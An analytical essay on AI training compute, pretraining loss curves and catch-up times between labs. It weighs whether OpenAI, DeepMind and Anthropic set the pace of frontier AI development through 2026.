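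Anthropic may have hidden a large run like this in 2024. It promised to release Claude 3.5 Opus by the end of that year but never did. According to Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic finished the model and used it to write training data and judge answers for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Bloomberg had reported only that the model was behind schedule. SemiAnalysis's account makes commercial sense because Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for its previous Opus and $15 for Sonnet, and customers had little reason to pay five times as much for a slightly better model. If this account is true, the compute listed for Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaves out the largest run that went into it.

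Better methods also reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that this requirement falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a run of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2026 would achieve as much as the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP that xAI used for Grok 4 in July 2025. The sixfold figure is an average over many developers and has a wide margin of error, but it makes Anthropic's statement less surprising.

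According to 机器之心, Kaplan goes further and argues that algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in ability, and that a developer might stay at the frontier without any single run above 10²⁶ FLOP. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need it. This fits the spending figures, in which final runs use only a small part of a lab's compute.

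Some support comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and had access to Anthropic's internal data. It estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. That is consistent with a steady rise in compute, but dprkay suspects that some of the 2026 Opus models used much less compute than even the steady trend would predict.

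### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI's GPT-5 is the clearest example of the change. Each earlier numbered GPT model had used far more training compute than the one before, but Epoch AI concluded in September 2025 that GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5. OpenAI had concentrated on reinforcement learning and other later stages of training, which it applied to a smaller model. The exact figures are uncertain, but Epoch AI is confident about which model used more.

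Part of the reason was a shortage of chips. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025. Each full GPT generation had used about a hundred times as much compute as the last, and continuing that pattern would have meant a run of around 10²⁷ FLOP. Josh You thought such a run would need at least 200,000 chips, and probably more, for months, while OpenAI also had to serve its users and run experiments. He called committing that many chips to one run "pretty irresponsible".

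GPT-4.5 had also disappointed. You believes OpenAI found it worse at programming than Anthropic's Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a much smaller model.

### Two loss curves

In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published the pretraining loss of their models, another measure of pretraining that doesn't require counting operations. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), gave the losses for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 and proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss. Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's figures since Claude 1.

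Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts the next token of text it has not seen. The evaluator takes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that came next, then averages over all tokens. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 100% would have a loss of zero. Assuming the usual natural logarithms, GPT-4's loss of about 0.91 corresponds to a typical probability of 40%, and the 0.732 of an OpenAI model that was still unreleased in November 2026 corresponds to 48%.

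Anthropic's and OpenAI's loss figures can't be compared directly. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company uses its own test text and units. OpenAI's text, for example, comes from its own codebase. Anthropic's best released model, Claude Fable 5.2, has a loss of 0.237 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has 0.761, but this does not make Claude three times as good. Only the shapes of the two companies' loss curves can be compared.

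The way a model divides text into tokens also affects its average loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 200. If one splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200 longer ones, their averages are 0.80 and 1.00.

Microsoft avoided both problems by testing its own MAI-2, which already uses the same tokens as OpenAI's models, on OpenAI's text with OpenAI's permission. MAI-2's loss was 0.819, close to that of the model underlying OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The result suggests that Microsoft, which has no recent model near the top of Epoch AI's compute table, was by late 2026 pretraining models only modestly weaker than OpenAI's best. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads AI at Microsoft, suggested that companies could report loss per byte of text, which doesn't depend on how a model splits the text into tokens.

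*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's loss curve. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Anthropic's loss also began to fall faster, but the change was smaller. It fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, or about 0.018 a year. Between April and November 2026 it fell from 0.250 to 0.225, counting an unreleased model, or about 0.043 a year.

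OpenAI attributes its drop mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to AI that helps with the research, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. gw (2026) explains this more fully in *gw's Shortform*, saying that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then, around March 2026, released the accumulated benefit of two years' research at once. By gw's account, it then trained several larger models with chips it previously couldn't use well. If gw is right, OpenAI may have passed Grok 4's training compute in 2026 without any public estimate showing it.

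Some of the bend may come from the measurement. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact, and OpenAI admits that its test text is small. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing in thezvi, doubts that this explains the bend, but he points out that GPT-4o splits text into tokens differently from GPT-4 and that the published figures may not correct for the change.

Mowshowitz also notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later, apart from a dip for GPT-4.5. This supports Epoch AI's account of GPT-5, since a smaller base model would have a higher loss than GPT-4.5. It also means almost all of OpenAI's progress in those years came after pretraining.

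A lower loss can come from a larger training run or a better method, so loss can't replace compute as a measure of who is ahead. Opus 5.5 is in a smaller class of models than Fable, but it reached a loss of 0.243 in September 2026, below the 0.250 that Fable 5 reached in June. Anthropic had probably improved its method, but the losses don't show by how much, or how many FLOP it used to train each model.

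### Compute, loss and ability

Kaplan compared pretraining loss with scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The scores and losses below come from his article, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* and by 机器之心. The compute estimates come from Epoch AI. A dash means that no figure from Epoch AI's table of notable models is used here.

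| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Pretraining loss, company's own scale | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | December 2024 | – | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | – | 0.902 | 149 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | October 2024 | – | 0.279 | 132.9 |
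| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first and let the stronger model through. Pachocki lists this weakness himself, in a list reproduced in Mint's *Explained*, where he says that step-by-step reasoning greatly improves a model without lowering its loss at all. He still defends loss as an early warning, saying that OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics only after the company moved to a model with a loss of about 0.76.

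GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have nearly equal losses, which is further evidence that OpenAI built all three on much the same pretrained model. The three Claude Sonnets probably share a base model too.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5 in the table provide a fair test of whether record compute still identifies the leaders, because they came out in the same month and Epoch AI estimated neither one's compute from test scores. It did use test scores for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so comparing their compute with their ability would be circular. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 140.5 to GPT-4.5's 137 with about a sixth of the compute. Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models as the public gets them, which could explain a gap of three or four points. But even if the two models were equally capable, their compute would differ greatly. At the top of its estimated range, 1.0 × 10²⁶,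 Claude would still have used half as much as GPT-4.5.

Kaplan's later scores show the same pattern. In November 2026 Fable 5.2 had 179.4 and GPT-6.2 Astra had 176.4, though Claude again had the better test conditions. That September, Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking firm, gave Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58 on its own index, the highest it had measured and narrowly ahead of GPT-6 Astra, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO Prospectus Leaked*. Anthropic was therefore level with OpenAI or ahead of it without a record training run, so measuring developers by compute records clearly understates its position.

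The case that the records overstate xAI is less direct, because neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's loss data include a Grok model, and comparing Grok 4 with the Claude models of 2026 would be unfair after a year of algorithmic progress. xAI has had the largest known training run since February 2025, but Epoch AI judged that both Grok 3 and Grok 4 performed poorly for the compute they used. That judgement is probably right, since many other developers reached a similar level with smaller runs, but it rests on a compute estimate that could be too high. If the estimate is too high, xAI is more efficient than it looks and its share of the growth is smaller. In either case, the present figures make xAI's lead look larger than its models justify.

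The link between compute and ability was much tighter up to GPT-4. OpenAI used about eight times as much compute for GPT-4 as for GPT-3.5, and loss fell by 0.08. With a further tenfold increase, for GPT-4.5, it fell by only 0.03. The link had started to weaken by early 2024. Ten weeks after Gemini 1.0 Ultra appeared, Google described Gemini 1.5 Pro as performing at a "broadly similar level", though Epoch AI estimates that it used a third of the compute.

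Progress on the general index of capability sped up at about the same time. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models, while training compute kept growing at its usual pace. According to a late 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, which breaks the scores down by lab, OpenAI's rate of progress about doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's only in late 2025, after which Anthropic took the lead. nostalgebraist suspects that both increases came from large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic adopted later. The fall in Anthropic's pretraining loss during 2026 suggests that better pretraining also played a part.

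A reader who trusts compute as a guide to leadership only up to 2023 can leave out the growth after that year. This removes only xAI's two records, because no model broke Gemini 1.0 Ultra's record until Grok 3. The other developers' shares of the growth since 2012 each rise slightly, and OpenAI then accounts for about half of the growth since GPT-3.

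## Did the developers with the largest runs set the pace?

OpenAI set a target for other developers with GPT-3 and probably sped up the race again with ChatGPT and GPT-4, but compute data cannot show how much longer other developers would have taken to train models that large without OpenAI. Others took 14 months to match GPT-3's training compute and nine months to match GPT-4's, or 16 months for GPT-4 if Google DeepMind is grouped with the three labs. Google held longer leads in the 2010s. Anthropic has never had the largest known training run, but by 2026 it was at or near the front in capability.

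### How long others took to catch up

The catch-up time is the time between a run by one of the three labs and the first run of at least that size by anyone else. The first five rows of the table give it for the main records of DeepMind and OpenAI, based on the dates and estimates in Epoch AI's table of notable models. For comparison, the other rows show how long it took any rival to match each of five records from other developers.

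| Record run | Published | First match | Published | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Lee (DeepMind) | Jan 2016 | GNMT (Google) | Sep 2016 | 8 |
| AlphaStar (DeepMind) | Oct 2019 | Meena (Google Brain) | Jan 2020 | 3 |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | Jurassic-1 (AI21 Labs) | Aug 2021 | 14 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Mar 2023 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google DeepMind) | Dec 2023 | 9 |
| GPT-4, with Google DeepMind among the three labs | Mar 2023 | Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | Jul 2024 | 16 |
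| DistBelief NNLM (Google) | Jan 2013 | SPPNet (Microsoft) | Jun 2014 | 17 |
| SNM-skip (Google) | Dec 2014 | AlphaGo Fan (DeepMind) | Oct 2015 | 10 |
| GNMT (Google) | Sep 2016 | ResNeXt (Facebook) | May 2018 | 19 |
| PaLM (Google) | Apr 2022 | GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | Nov 2022 | 8 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google DeepMind) | Dec 2023 | Grok 3 (xAI) | Feb 2025 | 14 |

OpenAI's leads were long but not exceptional. The estimate of GPT-3's lead is fairly reliable, because even if Jurassic-1 was slightly smaller than GPT-3, the lead lasted only two months longer, until Microsoft and Nvidia passed GPT-3.

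DeepMind's figures are much less certain. AlphaStar and Meena have the same rounded compute estimate. If AlphaStar in fact used more compute than Meena, the first model from outside the three labs to match it was Jurassic-1, and the catch-up time rises from three months to 21. If AlphaGo Zero's compute total includes the games it played against itself, nobody outside the three labs matched it for almost four years.

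Publication dates also understate each lead. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and further work before it launched GPT-4, according to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), so it had some version of the model by about September 2022. Rivals also held back finished models, usually without disclosing for how long, so the errors in the two sets of dates partly cancel.

### Why a lead is not a delay

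It is tempting to conclude that OpenAI brought runs of GPT-3's size forward by 14 months. But the developers who matched GPT-3 already knew that it worked. Some of them might have waited much longer otherwise, or never tried. The delay without OpenAI would then have been longer than the catch-up time:

delay without the leader = catch-up time + time the leader saved the follower

If the next run of GPT-3's size would have come a year later without GPT-3, in August 2022 instead of August 2021, then OpenAI brought runs of that size forward by about 26 months.

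Nobody has measured the second term for GPT-3, but a rough estimate for Chinese developers today is large. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, Chinese models trail American ones by six or seven months, but would trail by 13 or 14 if Chinese labs could not follow the Americans. The estimate builds on work by the think tank IFP, which started from the American labs' 16-fold advantage in compute. That advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months, and IFP estimated that training on the outputs of American models closes about half of that gap. The evidence that this training closes half the gap is thin, and both figures concern ability, not the size of training runs. Still, they suggest that a follower's visible gap can be half what it would be if the follower worked alone.

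The sum could also be wrong in the other direction, because OpenAI's researchers would have worked elsewhere if OpenAI had never existed. If Ilya Sutskever and others had stayed at Google, Google might have trained something like GPT-3 sooner than its own history suggests.

### What the 2020 scaling laws told rivals

In January 2020, four months before GPT-3, OpenAI published a way to predict what a bigger run would buy. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and measured the pretraining loss of each one. The loss fell along a smooth curve as compute rose. With their constant converted into FLOP, the curve is

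loss = (2.7 × 10²⁸ ÷ training compute)^0.05

Each tenfold increase in compute therefore cuts the loss by 11%. GPT-2, OpenAI's largest language model of 2019, used 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, for which the formula gives a loss of 2.28. That corresponds to a typical probability of 10% for the correct next token. At GPT-3's 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP the formula gives 1.77, or 17%. (The loss figures that OpenAI published in 2026 come from different text, so they don't belong on this scale.)

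A developer with this formula could estimate a model's performance before paying to train it. The paper's other findings also made large runs look less risky. The exact shape of the network hardly mattered, and the curve showed no sign of bending as compute increased by eight orders of magnitude. Kaplan and colleagues also recommended that a developer with ten times the compute train a model about five times as large on about twice as much text.

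The paper also gave reasons for caution. Kaplan and colleagues had no solid theoretical explanation for the curves, and they left open whether a lower loss would make a model better at useful tasks. Their formulas for compute and data also contradicted each other at about 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, so the curves had to break down by that point. GPT-3 used about a third of that compute, so a cautious rival could have concluded that the gains might run out soon after it. Google still trained PaLM in 2022 with about three times the 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP estimate.

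Someone else would probably have found the same pattern before long. Kaplan and colleagues cite a 2017 paper by Joel Hestness and others at the Chinese company Baidu as among the closest to their own. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) credits Kaplan's team with the narrower achievement of making the first systematic measurement for language models. DeepMind revised the sizing rules in 2022 with its Chinchilla model, which used far more text per parameter. Two of the three labs therefore wrote the best-known rules for sizing a language model, and both published them.

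### Signs that rivals responded

Several developers built models almost exactly the size of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. Jurassic-1 has 178 billion, Meta's OPT-175B has 175 billion and BLOOM has 176 billion. All three took 1.2 to 1.4 times as much compute as GPT-3. The developers were almost certainly trying to match GPT-3, because their models would be very unlikely to fall within 2% of one another in size if each had considered only its own budget.

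AI21 Labs also promoted its model, Jurassic-1, by comparing it with GPT-3. *Jurassic is (almost) All You Need* (2021), which tested Jurassic-1 on dialogue, reports AI21's claim that the model beat GPT-3 at learning a task from a few examples because it could fit more of them into a prompt.

These models copied GPT-3's scale and did little to raise the record. Google raised it more, so its behaviour matters more. The table shows how fast Google's largest run grew, excluding DeepMind. The last column allows for uncertainty about GNMT's compute.

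| Period | From and to | Growth per year | With GNMT at its lowest or highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2014 to Sep 2016 | SNM-skip to GNMT | 5.5-fold | 2.9 to 10 |
| Sep 2016 to Jan 2020 | GNMT to Meena | 2.3-fold | 1.6 to 3.3 |
| Jan 2020 to Apr 2022 | Meena to PaLM | 4.2-fold | 4.2 |

Whatever GNMT's true size, Google's largest run grew faster between Meena and PaLM, the period in which GPT-3 came out, than in the three years before. GPT-3 may have pushed Google to use more compute, but Google was already speeding up before GPT-3, as Meena used more than three times as much compute as T5 had three months earlier. Google's largest run had probably grown even faster between 2014 and 2016.

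OpenAI expected to affect its rivals. Before it launched GPT-4, it worried about "acceleration risk", meaning that a release could start a race, weaken safety standards and bring forward more powerful AI. It recruited expert forecasters to predict how the timing, publicity and commercial terms of the launch would change that risk. It had learned from recent releases that keeping quiet has limited benefit once people can easily try a new model. It also expected GPT-4's main international effect to be more demand for competing products in other countries. Google merged its two AI labs a month after GPT-4, under pressure from ChatGPT, which fits OpenAI's expectation of affecting its rivals well, although a company might overrate its own importance.

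A lab may also speed up its rivals without having the largest training run. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) presents an economic model in which each lab races harder as more labs compete for the same prize. If that is right, OpenAI and Anthropic sped up the race by joining it, whatever the size of their runs. The model is weak evidence for the size of the effect, because its parameters are based on the assumption that racing labs put half their compute into research.

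### Did GPT-3 and GPT-4 break the trend?

The main argument against a special role for OpenAI is that training compute kept to much the same trend through its big runs. Epoch AI projected compute forward from GPT-3 to GPT-4's release date. Growth of fourfold a year gives about half of GPT-4's estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and fivefold a year gives 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. GPT-4 falls between the two, which is consistent with the earlier trend.

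That test starts from an OpenAI model, though, and the data behind the growth rates include the three labs' own runs. A fairer test would use only growth rates from before GPT-3, which Epoch AI put at 3.2-fold a year for notable models and 6.9-fold for frontier models. Starting from GPT-3, those rates give between 8 × 10²⁴ and 6.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP for March 2023. GPT-4 falls inside this range, but the range is so wide that it could do so even if OpenAI had a large effect on the pace.

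The result also depends on which runs are used to draw the trend line. Between GNMT and Meena, two Google models that predate GPT-3, the compute used by the largest run outside the three labs grew 2.3-fold a year. At that rate, the largest such run would have used about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP by March 2023. GPT-4 used 14 times as much, a lead of about three years at the same rate.

A line drawn from GNMT to Grok 4, neither of which came from the three labs, leads to the opposite answer. The line is at 7 × 10²³ FLOP on GPT-3's date and 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP on GPT-4's, and both OpenAI models fall below it. If GNMT's training compute was at the low end of its range, the line passes close to both.

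OpenAI appears to have kept up with the field if the runs after GPT-3 count as independent of GPT-3, and to have jumped years ahead if they do not. xAI trained Grok 4 in an industry that OpenAI had changed, and if OpenAI prompted xAI to do larger runs, it also raised the end of the second line. The first line avoids this problem but depends on only two models, one with a very uncertain estimate. Epoch AI says it cannot rule out an acceleration, and its growth rate for notable models from February 2022 to May 2024 has a 90% interval of 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold a year.

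A steady trend could also have a cause that no single developer controls, such as cheaper chips. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), AI researchers estimated how much less progress there would have been over the past decade with half as much of any one of five inputs. They thought progress would have suffered most from a smaller fall in computing costs, and least from less researcher effort or less algorithmic progress. If falling costs did matter most, any one lab would be less important. But the estimates differed little between the inputs, and so many people answered 0% or 100% that some had probably misread the question. Epoch AI also attributes most of the growth in training compute to higher spending, and a smaller part to better chips. Spending depends on people's decisions, and GPT-3 and ChatGPT gave investors a reason to spend.

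### The record without the three labs

Another test is to delete the runs of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic and see what remains.

| Date | Actual record (FLOP) | Largest run outside the three labs (FLOP) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2016 | AlphaGo Lee, 1.9 × 10²¹ | SNM-skip, 3.0 × 10²⁰ | 6.3 |
| End of 2018 | ResNeXt, 8.7 × 10²¹ | The same | 1 |
| End of 2020 | GPT-3, 3.1 × 10²³ | Meena, 1.1 × 10²³ | 2.8 |
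| End of 2022 | Minerva, 2.7 × 10²⁴ | The same | 1 |
| April 2023 | GPT-4, 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Minerva, 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 7.8 |
| End of 2023 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 5.0 × 10²⁵ | The same | 1 |
| September 2025 | Grok 4, 5.0 × 10²⁶ | The same | 1 |

The three labs moved ahead several times, and each time another developer caught up. Removing Google DeepMind's runs as well leaves Inflection-2 as the largest remaining run at the end of 2023, with a fifth of Gemini's compute.

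On this evidence, the record in September 2025 would have been the same without the three labs. But some of the remaining runs may have been responses to theirs. xAI is the clearest case, because Elon Musk had co-chaired OpenAI and might not have started xAI without it. If xAI's runs are also excluded, the largest known run as of September 2025 is Meta's unfinished Llama 4 Behemoth, at 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is about a tenth of Grok 4's training compute, a gap of about 19 months at the 4.2-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI found for recent frontier models.

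Cottier and colleagues, writing in 2023, reached a middle conclusion from much of the same history. They found "a diverse ecosystem of companies steering AI progress", in which Google led for much of the 2010s and OpenAI then rapidly matched the scale of DeepMind's AlphaGo systems. By their estimates, Meta always trailed by at least a factor of six. They give the three labs a large role from 2016 onwards, partly because they use the older, larger figures for AlphaGo.

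### Products, motives and hidden runs

ChatGPT did more than any other product to start the present race, but it did not set a compute record. GPT-3.5, the model behind it, used about as much compute as Google's PaLM, and Google held the record when ChatGPT came out. Judged by compute alone, Google was setting the pace, yet its own leaders soon concluded that they had fallen dangerously behind.

The size of a run also doesn't show why a developer chose it, and the motive is clear only for the near-copies of GPT-3. Google may have trained PaLM because of GPT-3, the scaling laws, its own chips becoming cheaper to use, or all three, and the figure in the database would be 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in each case.

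Some runs are missing from the database at the time they matter. According to 机器之心, the loss data that Anthropic released in December 2026 include three internal models, from August, September and November, that it had not released. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. A lead like this can affect a company's plans, and rumours of it can affect its rivals' plans, long before outsiders can estimate the model's training compute.

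### Anthropic

Anthropic's founders helped set the pace before they started the company. Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei worked on the 2020 scaling laws at OpenAI.

As a company, Anthropic began with a more cautious policy. In March 2023 it wrote that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities, and that it had held back the first Claude, trained in spring 2022, until the gap with the best public models had narrowed. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, got the impression from a conversation with Amodei that Anthropic had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". The company never firmly promised this in public. When it released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, critics asked whether it had broken its word, and others replied that it might define "meaningfully" in its own way.

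Anthropic's training runs were consistent with the early policy. Claude 2, from July 2023, used less than a fifth of GPT-4's compute. Anthropic later changed how it used its compute, and by December 2026 it said that some of that year's Claude models had advanced the frontier.

Amodei went further, writing in October 2026 that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June and so probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. This is the company's own account, and it implies that Anthropic was months ahead of everyone else.

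Followers have treated Claude as a model worth copying. ChinaTalk cites Anthropic's disclosure that Chinese companies had run 16 million exchanges with Claude to collect training data. MiniMax ran about 13 million of them, with a focus on coding. By Anthropic's own count, a later campaign by Alibaba involved 151 million exchanges.

Anthropic's policy changed along with its position when it dropped its unilateral safety commitments in February 2026. Kaplan told TIME that the commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Frontier Voices. Amodei's essay on AI risk from early 2026 also argues that others will go ahead regardless, and Zvi Mowshowitz criticises it for that in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, on thezvi. If rivals would have moved just as fast without Anthropic, its models add little to the pace.

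Amodei's account of Anthropic's good influence is hard to reconcile with that premise. He asks people who join the company to tell the firms they turned down which safety practice attracted them, and he says those firms then take more interest in that practice. If rivals watch Anthropic closely enough to copy its safety practices, they presumably react to its models too.

Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence that METR found most informative about the speed of the company's research, because the information "could accelerate other AI developers" (METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026)). Some of Anthropic's researchers had published the scaling laws in full in 2020.

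Part of Anthropic's speed may come from research compute, which training-run data don't include. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses an equation in which software progress rises with research labour to the power 0.55 and research compute to the power 0.45. By this equation, a lab that quadruples its research compute makes progress 1.9 times as fast with the same staff. Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's recent acceleration, while METR estimates 80%. Under either estimate, Anthropic could pull ahead without a record-size training run.

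Anthropic's postponement of its next pretraining run from November 2026 to January 2027 is a poor test of whether rivals slow down when Anthropic does. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), smaller research projects continue and will make up some of the lost time. Tech Trenches also points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date.

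The companies deny that any one of them controls the pace. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives who believe they cannot safely slow the race on their own. That belief is convenient for a company that wants to keep going, but rivals do have little reason to wait for one another. The voluntary accord that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September 2026 doesn't address the pace of development.

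ChinaTalk's estimate suggests that leading developers set part of their followers' pace by deciding when to release models, however much compute they used. If American labs held each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese labs would lose roughly six months of new models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change.
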